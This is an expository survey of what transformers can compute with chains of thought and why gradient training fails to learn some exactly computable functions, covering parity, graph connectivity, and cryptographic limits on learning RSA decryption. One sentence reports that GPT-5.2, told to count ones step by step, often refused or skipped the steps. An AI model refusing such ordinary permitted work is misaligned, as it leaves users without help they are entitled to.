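*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) gave the first proof that transformers are Turing complete. The transformers in this proof compute with exact fractions of unlimited precision and can feed whole vectors of them back as input. *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinković, 2021) also required each output to represent a symbol from a finite alphabet, as a written token does. Neither proof limits the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal asked what a transformer can compute on an input of length n if it writes t(n) intermediate tokens.

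A logarithmic number of intermediate tokens adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such chains solve only problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and Li and colleagues tightened this to TC0, the limit for a single pass, under a simplified number format. If there are two possible tokens at each step, a chain of log₂ n tokens is one of n possible texts. A circuit can check all n in parallel, discard any that contain a token the network would not have generated, and read the answer from the one that remains.

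Given an input of n tokens, a transformer that writes about n intermediate tokens can do anything that a Turing machine does in n steps, which includes recognising every regular language. It can do no more than a Turing machine does in roughly n² steps, apart from logarithmic factors, because a model that reads n tokens and writes t makes about (n + t)² comparisons between positions.

Transformers that write out a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. They can solve every problem in P because they can simulate Turing machines, and no others because they make only polynomially many comparisons. With a long enough chain, they can therefore represent a solution to Horn satisfiability, which is probably out of reach even for networks of logarithmic depth.

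Models can solve more problems as their chains grow longer. Let r(n) be any budget of at least n tokens that grows regularly. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026), for every ε > 0, some problem can be solved with r^(1+ε) tokens but not with r. For example, n^1.01 tokens can do more than n. Translating chains into Turing machines and applying the time hierarchy theorem shows only that r⁹ tokens can do more than r, which is a much coarser result.

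Le and colleagues refine this result by padding the input with blank symbols. This makes the input longer, so a given number of tokens becomes a smaller power of its length. If r tokens were as powerful as r^(1+ε), padding would extend the equality to r^(1+2ε), then to r^(1+3ε), and eventually past r⁹, a contradiction. The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it does not identify a natural task that requires the longer chain.

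Li and colleagues instead have the network simulate a circuit, writing one token per gate. They list the gates so that each comes after its inputs. Each position's encoding vector stores the type of the next gate and the locations of its inputs. Attention fetches the input bits, the neurons apply the gate, and the network writes the resulting bit. To evaluate (NOT x₁) AND x₂ on the input 0, 1, the network first writes 1 for the NOT gate, then fetches that 1 together with x₂ and writes 1 for the AND gate. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-bit numbers takes about n² tokens this way.

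This construction works at constant precision, but it allows different weights for each input length because the position vectors contain the circuit. It therefore also covers the non-uniform circuit families that solve problems no algorithm can solve.

Guhao Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers evaluate expressions in modular arithmetic, which they probably cannot do in one pass. The chain can rewrite the expression one operation at a time. Modulo 11, 2 + 2 × (5 − 1) + 3 becomes 2 + 2 × 4 + 3, then 2 + 8 + 3, then 10 + 3, and finally 2. For n operations, copying out the whole expression each time takes about n² tokens, while writing only the new value, as in the circuit simulation, takes about n.

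### Precision and context length

Merrill and Sabharwal allow c log(n + t) bits of precision, which grows with the length of the text. They also assume that attention averages over only the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models use the softmax function, which gives every position some weight. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision can also simulate every Turing machine, so this second assumption is not essential.

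Limiting a transformer to a fixed number of bits of precision is a more serious restriction. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that if repeating part of a task's input keeps producing new answers, a single fixed-precision transformer fails on some inputs, even if it writes a chain of thought. Computing the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1 is one such task, since every additional "+ 1" changes the total. The transformers in their proof encode positions as angles, a common method. At fixed precision, the angles eventually repeat and very small attention weights round to zero.

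*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) seems to contradict this. It describes a one-layer transformer of constant precision that simulates a Post machine, a Turing-complete device whose memory is a queue. But the network's attention fetches the token a set distance back, and that distance has to match the amount of memory the computation needs. The weights can stay the same, but the way the network handles positions still changes as inputs get longer.

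Qiao and colleagues show that, even with unlimited precision, changing one earlier token in a text of length n moves the final output by at most C(ln n)^(L−1)/n, where C depends on the network. Changing one digit of a sum changes the answer, so the gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong tokens must shrink towards zero as the input grows. Their definition of the network omits layer normalisation, which Merrill and Sabharwal use to magnify small differences.

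Real models also have a maximum context length, which the input and the chain share. A model that fills its context can no longer read the full log, so the simulation theorems stop applying.

### The price of a long chain

Even when a model writes out its steps, a hard problem can require an impractically long chain, because the length depends on the algorithm. Suppose a model uses trial division to factor the product of two 34-bit primes, which has 20 or 21 digits. The smaller prime can be close to 2³⁴, so the model may have to try about 2³³, or 8.6 billion, odd candidates. An ordinary program can do these divisions in minutes. At ten tokens per candidate, which is optimistic for numbers of this size, the model's chain would have 86 billion tokens, about 336,000 times a context of 256,000 tokens. Attention would also compare each token with all earlier ones, requiring about 3.7 × 10²¹ comparisons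 in every layer.

A better algorithm would shorten the chain. Pollard's rho method typically needs on the order of 100,000 steps for a number like this, though each step multiplies numbers of about 20 digits. But a method that factored integers of every size with chains of polynomial length would be a polynomial-time factoring algorithm.

The same reasoning gives a general lower bound on chain length. A Turing machine can simulate t tokens in about (n + t)² steps, so a task that takes every algorithm at least time T, with T much larger than n², needs at least about √T tokens. This bound is seldom useful in practice because, as *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) points out, there are almost no proofs that a specific problem in P needs more than linear time.

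Researchers have proved stronger bounds for simplified transformers. A transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which each head reads exactly one position. Tomlinson and colleagues instead limit the flow of information. Wherever the text is cut, the next token can depend on the part before the cut only through a fixed-size summary and a fixed number of individual tokens. The table gives the bounds up to constant factors.

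| Task | Simplified model | Tokens required | Tokens that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | One position per head | n | n |
| Middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers | One position per head | n | n log n |
| Median of n numbers | One position per head | n | n |
| Whether n bits contain more ones than zeros | Limited information flow | n | n log n |
| Whether two of n numbers and the last one sum to 0 modulo m | Limited information flow | n | n |
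| Whether a path connects two nodes in a graph with v nodes and e edges | Limited information flow | e | v² |

The proof for parity starts by fixing some of the input bits. Amiri and colleagues show that a suitable choice draws the attention heads away from most of the remaining bits, so that each vector depends on at most c of them, where c does not grow with n. If the chain is much shorter than n, fixing a few more bits for each written token determines the whole chain and therefore the model's answer. Many input bits are still free at that point, and flipping any one of them would change the parity but not the answer, so a chain that short cannot compute parity.

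These bounds depend heavily on the model. Parity needs no chain under the limit on information flow, because one bit can summarise everything before the cut. Majority needs a chain of linear length under that limit, but a transformer that averages exactly can decide it in one pass by comparing the mean of the bits with 1/2. So neither set of bounds applies to every transformer with logarithmic precision.

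Experiments suggest that the bounds are still somewhat informative about trained models. Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, on the last three tasks in the table at sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 instances of each size. Accuracy fell towards chance without reasoning but was nearly perfect with it, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. That growth could simply reflect a wordy style, so a second test is more informative. When the model had to write its reasoning in 50 or 100 words, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy on the zero-sum and path tasks, while 200 words were enough even at size 101.

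The chain can be shorter by a constant factor. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity for up to 500 bits, and the networks still succeeded when the chain recorded only every second or third running parity. Some tasks also need far fewer than n tokens. If each entry in a list of n numbers gives the position of another entry, following k pointers takes k tokens, however long the list is.

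### Filler tokens and looped layers

A model can also write tokens that carry no information, such as a row of dots. These filler tokens add positions, which lets the network do more work in parallel, but they don't add depth. Because the dots are the same for every input, they could be included in the input from the start, and the network could do the whole computation in a single pass. A polynomial number of filler tokens therefore leaves a transformer within TC0.

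The restriction is stricter for the hard-attention networks that Amiri and colleagues study. They prove that computing parity with dots alone requires more than polynomially many dots, whereas n informative tokens are enough. In their experiments, dots helped much less than running parities, even when the dots far outnumbered the input bits. Li and colleagues cite an earlier test in which language models prompted to write dots did no better than when answering directly.

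A looped transformer gains depth by feeding the vectors from its last layer back into its first and running the same stack again before writing anything, so k loops of L layers give a depth of kL. Each loop updates all positions at once and passes on entire vectors, while a chain of thought adds one token at a time. As with extra layers, about log n loops are in principle enough to compose n rearrangements, whereas the chain described earlier takes n tokens. But unless the input includes padding, a looped network has only its n vectors as memory, while each token in a chain adds a new place to store a result.

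Tomlinson and colleagues suggest looped transformers as a possible way to avoid chains of thought that grow linearly with the input. However, neither loops nor filler tokens leave a written record that a person could check step by step.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Like the universal approximation theorem, the simulations of Turing machines and circuits show only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the upper limits do apply to trained models. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows how far what transformers learn may fall short of what they can compute. In its idealised theory of learning from short examples, chains over a fixed alphabet generalise reliably only on tasks in TC0.

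A trained model may also fail to use a procedure that it can carry out. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the ones in a string step by step. It often refused, or gave a wrong total without writing out the steps, although its near-perfect accuracy with reasoning on suggests that it could count them.

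## Which exact functions gradient training finds

Gradient descent can fail to find a function even when a tiny network can represent it exactly. The standard example is a version of parity in which only some of the bits count. The network trains on random d-bit strings, each labelled with the parity of its bits at a fixed set of positions, which is chosen at random and kept secret. If the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the string 10110 has three ones there, so its label is "odd".

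*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) gives a construction that computes any function of this kind on d bits with one hidden layer of about 3d/2 neurons. Each neuron adds up the bits at the secret positions to get a count s, subtracts a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. For each even number e, three neurons subtract e − ½, e and e + ½, and the output layer combines them with weights 1, −2 and 1. The combination equals ½ if s = e and 0 if s is any other whole number. Adding these combinations over all the even numbers from 0 to d gives ½ when s is even and 0 when it is odd. There are 16 even numbers from 0 to 30, so 48 neurons are enough for any subset of 30 bits.

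Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks of this shape with 10d hidden neurons, far more than the construction needs. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew. At around d = 30, the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

### Why the gradient reveals so little

Let x be a string of d bits, and let h(x) be 1 if the bits in a secret subset of positions have even parity and −1 if they have odd parity. Each of the 2^d possible subsets gives a different function h, and any two of these functions are uncorrelated over random inputs. Their product is the parity of the positions in exactly one of the two subsets, which is 1 half the time and −1 half the time. A guess that gets all but one of the secret positions right therefore predicts the labels no better than a coin toss, so training cannot approach the answer gradually.

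Now let p(x) be the network's output and g(x) the rate at which it changes when one particular weight increases. If the loss is ½(p(x) − h(x))², the gradient for that weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[p(x)\,g(x)]-\mathbb{E}[h(x)\,g(x)],$$

where 𝔼 is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the secret subset, and it measures how strongly g correlates with h. Because the functions h are mutually uncorrelated, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most 𝔼[g(x)²], much as the squares of a vector's coordinates add up to its squared length. The average square is therefore at most 𝔼[g(x)²]/2^d. Adding this up over all the weights gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues:

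$$\text{variance of the gradient over random subsets}\;\le\;\frac{G^2}{2^d},$$

where G² is the sum of 𝔼[g(x)²] over all weights.

With d = 30, the variance is at most about a billionth of G², so the gradients for two subsets typically differ by an amount on the order of its square root, about G/33,000. A computer could measure that difference by averaging over every possible input. But training estimates the gradient from a random batch, and the sampling error of an average over N examples shrinks only as 1/√N. Each step would need roughly a billion examples, about as many as there are 30-bit strings, to bring the sampling error down to the size of the difference.

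The bound does not depend directly on the number of layers or neurons, so a larger network does not help unless G grows exponentially. At 48 bits, the signal is about one part in 17 million, which is the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

The examples themselves contain plenty of information, because each one gives an equation about which positions are in the subset. Suppose d = 3, and the labels of 110, 011 and 010 are odd, even and odd. The third example shows that position 2 is in the subset. The first then shows that position 1 is not, and the second shows that position 3 is. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, works for any d. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that this method needs a number of examples proportional to d and about d³ steps. For 30 bits, that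 means a few dozen examples and about 27,000 steps.

### Statistical queries and noisy gradients

Learning theorists knew of a similar failure long before deep learning. In statistical-query learning, an algorithm can only ask for averages over the data, such as how often the first bit is 1, and each answer may be off by a set tolerance. Parities are the classic example of functions that such algorithms cannot learn efficiently. Almost every subset gives nearly the same answer to any given query, so a reasonable number of approximate answers does not identify the secret subset.

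A gradient over the whole data distribution is also a list of averages, one for each weight. If every average has a small error, gradient descent is a statistical-query algorithm, so it cannot learn anything that such algorithms cannot. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues credit the formal proof to Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala.

Some of these proofs let an adversary choose the errors, within the tolerance. The adversary can answer every request with the average gradient over all possible subsets, so training follows the same path whatever the secret is. Kim and Suzuki point out that one earlier theorem of this kind holds only for certain adversarial errors, although its wording suggested that it covered any sufficiently large error.

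The result also extends to finite training sets, but the guarantee of failure is weaker there. In a sample of n strings, two different parities are correlated by chance at about 1/√n, so an exponentially small error is no longer enough to hide the differences between them. The theorem assumes that the network processes each example separately, which rules out Gaussian elimination.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, replace the adversary with random noise. They prove that noisy gradient descent on full gradients or very large batches cannot learn random parities in polynomially many steps, whatever the starting weights. They also show that noisy full-gradient descent learns the parity of k secret bits efficiently if and only if k stays constant as the input grows. With 30 positions, for example, there are 4,060 possible sets of three secret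 bits but about 155 million sets of 15.

The same paper proves that training on one example at a time can avoid the limit. If any polynomial-time algorithm can learn a family of functions from examples, then some network of polynomial size can also learn it by gradient descent on single examples, even with some noise. The network's starting weights are chosen so that training emulates the learning algorithm. The gradient from a single example depends on that example's individual bits, and averaging over many examples would obscure this information. A network could in this way carry out Gaussian elimination through ordinary gradient steps.

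Gradient descent might still learn parities if its gradients are exact, since the signal in a parity gradient is tiny but not zero. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) notes that the 2017 variance bound does not by itself prove that gradient descent fails. It also states the belief, without proving it at that point, that carefully chosen starting weights would let gradient descent learn random parities in polynomial time.

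These caveats have little bearing on ordinary training, because random starting weights do not contain a program for Gaussian elimination. But they mean that no proof of failure can cover every form of gradient descent. Any such proof must assume noise, large batches or a restriction on the starting weights.

### Sensitivity to single bits

Computing the parity of the whole string involves no secret subset, so the argument about 2^d subsets does not apply. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state, learn it easily, but transformers do not, although weights that compute it exist. Altabaa and colleagues attribute their small transformers' failure on parity to optimisation, whereas several theories had predicted failure because of limited expressive power.

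In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trace the difficulty to average sensitivity, the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer, averaged over all inputs. For a string of 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101, because every flip changes the answer. Majority has about 8, because a flip changes the answer only when the other bits are tied. The function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

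Flipping one of n input bits reverses their parity, but a single bit usually has an influence of only about 1/n in a transformer. To compute parity, the transformer must amplify this influence enough to reverse its answer. Layer normalisation can do this because rescaling a vector whose entries are almost equal magnifies their differences, but it also magnifies the effect of small changes in the weights.

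Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all the weights move by a small random amount. For a transformer whose outputs are 1 and −1, they prove that for long enough inputs, sharpness is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that is tiny for wide networks. For parity this ratio is 1, so the bound stays close to 1 however small the random change is. The squared change would also be 1 if the altered network answered 0 to every input and so had lost all information about the parity. For majority the ratio tends to zero as inputs get longer, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on sharpness.

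Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority, the first bit and the mean, and barely rose with length. When the transformers learned 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

Sensitivity also affects how transformers generalise to unseen inputs. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labelled by a random function. Over all 1,024 strings, the learned functions were less sensitive than the originals. A transformer that has fitted part of a highly sensitive exact task may therefore learn a less sensitive rule that is wrong on other inputs.

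These results do not quite prove that training must fail. The theorem applies to very long inputs and to transformers in which each position can attend to all others, and it describes the solutions rather than how training proceeds. The experiments excluded runs that did not converge, so they show what successful solutions look like but not how often training finds them.

### How many tokens must be combined at once

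Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a different measure of a task's difficulty, called its globality degree. This is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the count of each symbol in the whole input, give some information about the answer. The information can be slight, but it must not shrink faster than some power of 1/n as the input length n grows. For the parity of k secret bits, with k at most n/2, the degree is k, because any k − 1 of those bits are independent of the answer.

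They illustrate the idea with graphs on 2n vertices. Each graph is either a single cycle through all the vertices or two separate cycles of length n, and the task is to decide whether a path connects two given vertices. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 training steps, each on 512 new graphs. For larger models, with up to 85 million parameters, the training needed also rose steeply with n. Depth is unlikely to be the obstacle at this size, since repeatedly doubling the length of the known paths covers seven edges in three rounds.

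On ordinary random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, by contrast, a transformer exceeded 80 per cent accuracy after about 2,000 steps. Abbe and colleagues found evidence that it relied on shortcuts such as the number of edges at each vertex.

They conjecture that a standard transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat chance exactly when the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They prove only part of this "globality barrier", showing that training on full gradients with noise or rounding fails on a variant of the task where inputs have either one cycle or three.

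Sensitivity and globality lead to opposite predictions about how hard it is to learn the parity of the whole string. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, so it should be hard. But the number of ones determines the answer, and globality is defined with that count already given, which places the task among the easiest. The failure that Altabaa and colleagues observed fits the sensitivity prediction better, though experiments at limited lengths cannot refute a conjecture about long inputs. Globality is better suited to tasks like the cycle problem, where the input is a list of edges and flipping one bit has no obvious counterpart.

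### Supervising the steps

Training can find secret parities if the network is also trained to produce intermediate results. For eight secret positions, these could be the parities of four pairs, then of two groups of four, and finally of all eight. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that a simple recurrent network can learn the parity of d/2 secret bits in a polynomial number of updates when the training data include such partial parities. The proof uses teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct earlier results during training, even where its own were wrong. At test time the network uses its own results, but the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at the individual steps.

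Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, and their proof shows where the training signal comes from. To learn a partial parity, the network must find the two earlier values that it combines. Multiplying the correct partial result by two candidate values, each 1 or −1, and adding up the products over n examples gives a total of n for the right pair, because every product is 1. For a wrong pair, the products are a random mixture of 1 and −1, and the total is usually only a little above √n. With somewhat more than d² examples, a single gradient update identifies the right pair at every step. If 32 of 64 bits are secret, the last step has 4,371 candidate pairs, compared with about 1.8 × 10^18 possible subsets for a network trained only on final answers.

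They tested this with 100,000 strings of 64 bits. A network trained only on final answers never did better than always outputting 0. A second network worked through the steps on its own and was graded on each one, but its early mistakes spoiled the later steps, and its final answers did not improve either. A network trained with teacher forcing solved the task, and so did one that blocked later steps until the earlier ones became informative.

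The proof assumes a transformer whose neurons already compute the parity of two values and whose attention depends only on position, so training only has to find which positions to combine. Someone who knows the secret also has to supply the partial parities.

For the parity of the whole string, the intermediate steps reveal no secret. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing trains a one-layer transformer to solve this task with a chain of thought. Both measures of difficulty explain why the steps help. Each new running parity depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so the globality degree falls to 2 and the sensitivity of a step no longer grows with the input's length. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low in networks trained this way, even at lengths of about 300.

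Letting a transformer write intermediate steps is not enough if training gives no feedback on them. Abbe and colleagues extend their impossibility proof to transformers that write intermediate text but learn only from the final answer. But transformers trained on correct records of a walk around the cycle learned the task easily, since each step only required finding the next vertex.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found the same gap with images. Their networks saw k small pictures, each of a line sloping up or down, and had to give the parity of the slopes. Networks that also received each line's slope learned far faster. These networks trained for 2,500 steps, while networks that received only the final answer trained for 20,000 and made no progress once k was large.

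Wies and colleagues extend their theorem to every function in P, including some that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn from final answers alone. However, the intermediate results used for training have to come from a known algorithm. Records of trial division could teach a network to factor by trial division, but not by a faster method.

### Graph connectivity and the choice of training data

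Training can also produce the wrong rule even when the network could represent the right one. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to decide, for every pair of vertices in a graph, whether a path connects them. The input was a table with a 1 wherever two vertices share an edge. After training on random graphs with 20 vertices, the networks classified every pair correctly in nearly all new random graphs, but in almost no graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices each. Adding layers and searching over training settings did not help.

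The number of layers limits how long a path a network can follow. Ye and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer in which each layer multiplies three copies of the current table of connections, so a table covering paths of up to r edges becomes one covering paths of up to 3r. The first table covers single edges, so L layers can handle every graph of diameter up to 3^L, where the diameter is the greatest distance between any two connected vertices. They also prove that every simplified transformer with L layers and nonnegative weights fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. As predicted, trained networks were reliable up to a distance of 9 with two layers and 27 with three, even though training allowed negative weights.

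A chain of ten vertices has a diameter of 9, so two layers are enough, and the failure on chains must come from training. Ye and colleagues show that if the simplified network treats all vertices alike, the weights of each layer split into two parts. One part carries out the correct algorithm by passing information along edges. The other uses only the number of neighbours each vertex has, so it predicts a path between any two vertices with many neighbours, which is usually right on random graphs.

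The training graphs determine whether the correct algorithm or the neighbour-counting rule dominates. When two connected vertices are too far apart for the algorithm, only the rule can lower the loss, so the gradient strengthens it. Disconnected graphs weaken the rule, because there it predicts paths that do not exist. If most training graphs are within the network's range, the algorithm dominates, at least under the proof's assumptions, which include nonnegative weights and a particular loss.

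The remedy also worked for standard transformers. When Ye and colleagues trained the two-layer network only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it succeeded on the chains and did better on pairs of cliques, which are groups of vertices all joined to one another by edges. Including a small proportion of graphs with larger diameters did no harm, but training only on easy graphs hurt performance. One-layer networks, whose limit is 3, did best overall when the training set included graphs of diameter 3 but none with a larger diameter. Harder examples can thus make a network less exact if they exceed what its depth can handle.

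With any fixed number of layers, even the correct solution works only up to a certain distance, so it can't cover every graph. Thirteen layers would be enough for paths of about 1.6 million edges.

### Wolfram's trade-off

Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, proposed a more general explanation in a 2023 essay about ChatGPT. He calls a computation irreducible if the quickest way to learn its result is to go through its steps. He argues that the more a system makes real use of its computational power, the more irreducible its behaviour becomes and the harder it is to train.

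The sharp solutions that Hahn and Rofin found for parity fit this idea, because small changes to the weights have large effects on the output. Secret parities, which depend on an unknown subset of the input bits, fit it poorly. A few dozen neurons can compute one, and Gaussian elimination finds the subset quickly. Networks are hard to train on them because a partly correct guess at the subset does not reduce the error, which has little to do with computational power.

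Recurrent networks with a suitable state can track rearrangements of five objects over sequences of any length, which a transformer probably cannot do in one pass. They also learn the parity of a whole string more easily than transformers do.

Step supervision is the clearest counterexample to a strict trade-off between computational power and trainability. A chain of thought extends what a transformer can compute from TC0 to all of P, and supervising its steps also makes parity much easier to learn. A weaker version of Wolfram's claim may hold for networks trained only on final answers, since they have to learn more at once when the computation is longer. The claim is hard to test more precisely because Wolfram did not define a measure of power or trainability.

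## Functions that can be computed but not learned

Gradient descent fails to learn the parity of a secret subset of the input bits, but Gaussian elimination learns it from a few dozen examples, so the difficulty lies in the training method. Some other functions seem to be out of reach for every efficient method, even though a small circuit can compute each of them and anyone can produce as many examples as they like. The evidence is that an efficient method for learning these functions would break a widely used encryption system.

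### Approximate and exact learning

The standard definition of efficient learning, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, goes back to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. The learner receives random inputs from an unknown distribution, each labelled by an unknown function f from a known class, such as the parities of n bits. It also receives two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a program whose output differs from f on less than a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution. It must succeed for every function in the class and every distribution, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

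The learned program may take any form, as long as it runs in polynomial time. A proof that a class has no PAC learner therefore covers every kind of network and every training method that runs in polynomial time. Some proofs also rule out weak learners, which only need an accuracy of at least 1/2 + 1/p(n) for some polynomial p.

PAC learning tolerates mistakes on rare inputs. In Angluin's model of exact learning, the learner must identify f exactly, but can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and the teacher gives the value of f there. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies an input on which it is wrong. Random examples can replace equivalence queries if a small error is acceptable. A rule that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs has only about a 1 per cent chance of passing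 460 random tests.

### Learning to read encrypted messages

Besides the semiprime N = p × q, an RSA key has a public exponent e and a secret exponent d. The product of e and d must leave remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To encrypt a message x, which is a number below N, the sender computes x^e modulo N. The key's owner raises the result to the power d modulo N and gets x back.

If N = 33 = 3 × 11, the public exponent can be 3 and the secret exponent 7, because (p − 1)(q − 1) = 2 × 10 = 20 and 3 × 7 = 21 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 20. The message 5 then encrypts to 26, since 5³ = 125 = 3 × 33 + 26.

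Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), turned decryption into a learning problem. The function to learn takes an encrypted message and returns the last bit of the original, which is 1 if the original is odd and 0 if it is even. An attacker without the secret exponent cannot read this bit off an intercepted message, but can easily make training examples by encrypting random messages and labelling each result with the last bit of its original. The attacker can therefore train a learner using only the public key, then apply the learned program to other people's encrypted messages.

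Predicting the last bit of a message is enough to recover the whole message. Suppose the learned program is always right, and the attacker wants to decrypt 26. Multiplying 26 by 2³ modulo 33 gives an encryption of twice the message. Because N is odd, twice the message modulo N is even if the message is below N/2 and odd if it is above, so the program's answer halves the range of possible messages, and each further doubling halves it again. Here the message is 5, and doubling it repeatedly modulo 33 gives 10, 20, 7, 14 and 28, with last bits 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The attacker sees only these bits, which place the message between 4.1 and 5.2, so it must be 5.

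Because a real learner would make mistakes, Kearns and Valiant rely on a 1988 theorem by Alexi and colleagues. It shows that even a program that predicts the last bit only slightly better than a coin toss can be used to decrypt messages. So if RSA is secure, no efficient learner can do even slightly better than guessing.

### A shallow circuit that holds the key

Someone who knows the secret exponent can easily compute the same bit. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, the seventh power of 26 is the product of its first, second and fourth powers. Modulo 33, these are 26, 16 and 25. Their product is 10,400 = 315 × 33 + 5, so the message is 5 and its last bit is 1.

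Finding the powers is the slow part, because each one is the square of the one before. A 2,048-bit key requires about 2,000 squarings in a row, and nobody knows how to do them in constant depth. Kearns and Valiant avoid the problem by including the powers in each example. For the message 5, the input becomes 26, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16 and 25, followed by N = 33 and e = 3. This does not weaken the encryption, since anyone can work out the powers from the encrypted message and N. With the powers included, the input for a 2,048-bit key is about 4.2 million bits long.

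Given the powers, a circuit with the secret exponent built in only has to select the right ones, multiply them together, divide by N and output the last bit of the remainder. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply many numbers together and divide, so the whole computation is in TC0 if each key has its own circuit. For any given key, there are therefore weights that let even a fixed-depth transformer compute the function, at least with padding.

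This limit is harder to get around than the one for secret parities, because the argument applies to any training procedure that runs in polynomial time. Larger networks, updates on single examples and different starting weights do not help, unless the starting weights already contain the secret exponent. Abbe and Sandon showed that gradient descent can emulate any efficient learner, but if RSA is secure, no efficient learner exists for this problem.

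Step-by-step records would also make the function easy to learn, but only someone with the key can write them. For the message 5, the running products are 26, 20 and 5. These show which of the supplied powers were multiplied to get the answer, so they reveal the secret exponent one bit at a time.

### What each version assumes

Kearns and Valiant give three versions of the argument, and in each one the learner has to predict a different bit.

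| Bit to predict | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The last bit of an RSA message | Decrypting RSA without the key is hard |
| Whether a number is a square modulo N | Telling squares from certain non-squares modulo N is hard |
| The last bit of a particular square root modulo N | Factoring Blum integers is hard |

A Blum integer, such as 33, is a product of two primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. An efficient factoring method would defeat all three assumptions. The converse is known only for the last assumption. Nobody has proved that decrypting RSA or recognising squares is as hard as factoring.

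Finding square roots modulo a number is as hard as factoring that number, because two different roots of the same square can reveal a factor. Modulo 33, for example, 4 and 7 both have the square 16, and their difference, 3, divides 33. An attacker with a program that finds square roots can square random numbers and run the program on each square until it returns a root whose difference from the original number reveals a factor. A weak learner for the third version would therefore yield an efficient factoring method.

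If someone found such a method, these proofs would no longer apply, but other proofs do not depend on factoring. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had already shown that polynomial-size circuits are unlearnable if any one-way function exists, that is, a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. This assumption is weaker than the assumption that factoring is hard, but the result is also weaker, because the unlearnable functions may need deep circuits.

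The RSA argument also uses unusual inputs. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) proves that shallow networks of ordinary neurons are hard to learn even when the inputs follow a normal distribution. The proof relies on an assumption about local pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

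Letting the learner choose inputs helps with some classes. Angluin's algorithm learns finite-state machines in polynomial time from membership and equivalence queries, whereas random examples are not enough under the assumptions in the table. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Michael Kharitonov, shows under the same three assumptions that queries do not help with constant-depth threshold circuits. The simple RSA argument does not prove this, because an attacker without the key could not answer the learner's queries. The paper instead uses encryption that stays secure even if the attacker can have other messages decrypted.

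### Problems whose examples are hard to make

The RSA argument depends on examples being easy to generate. For NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP, generating labelled examples is itself an obstacle. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove that, unless NP = coNP, any efficient generator of labelled examples for such a problem covers only an easier part of it. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, whereas in NP the "yes" answers do. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ.

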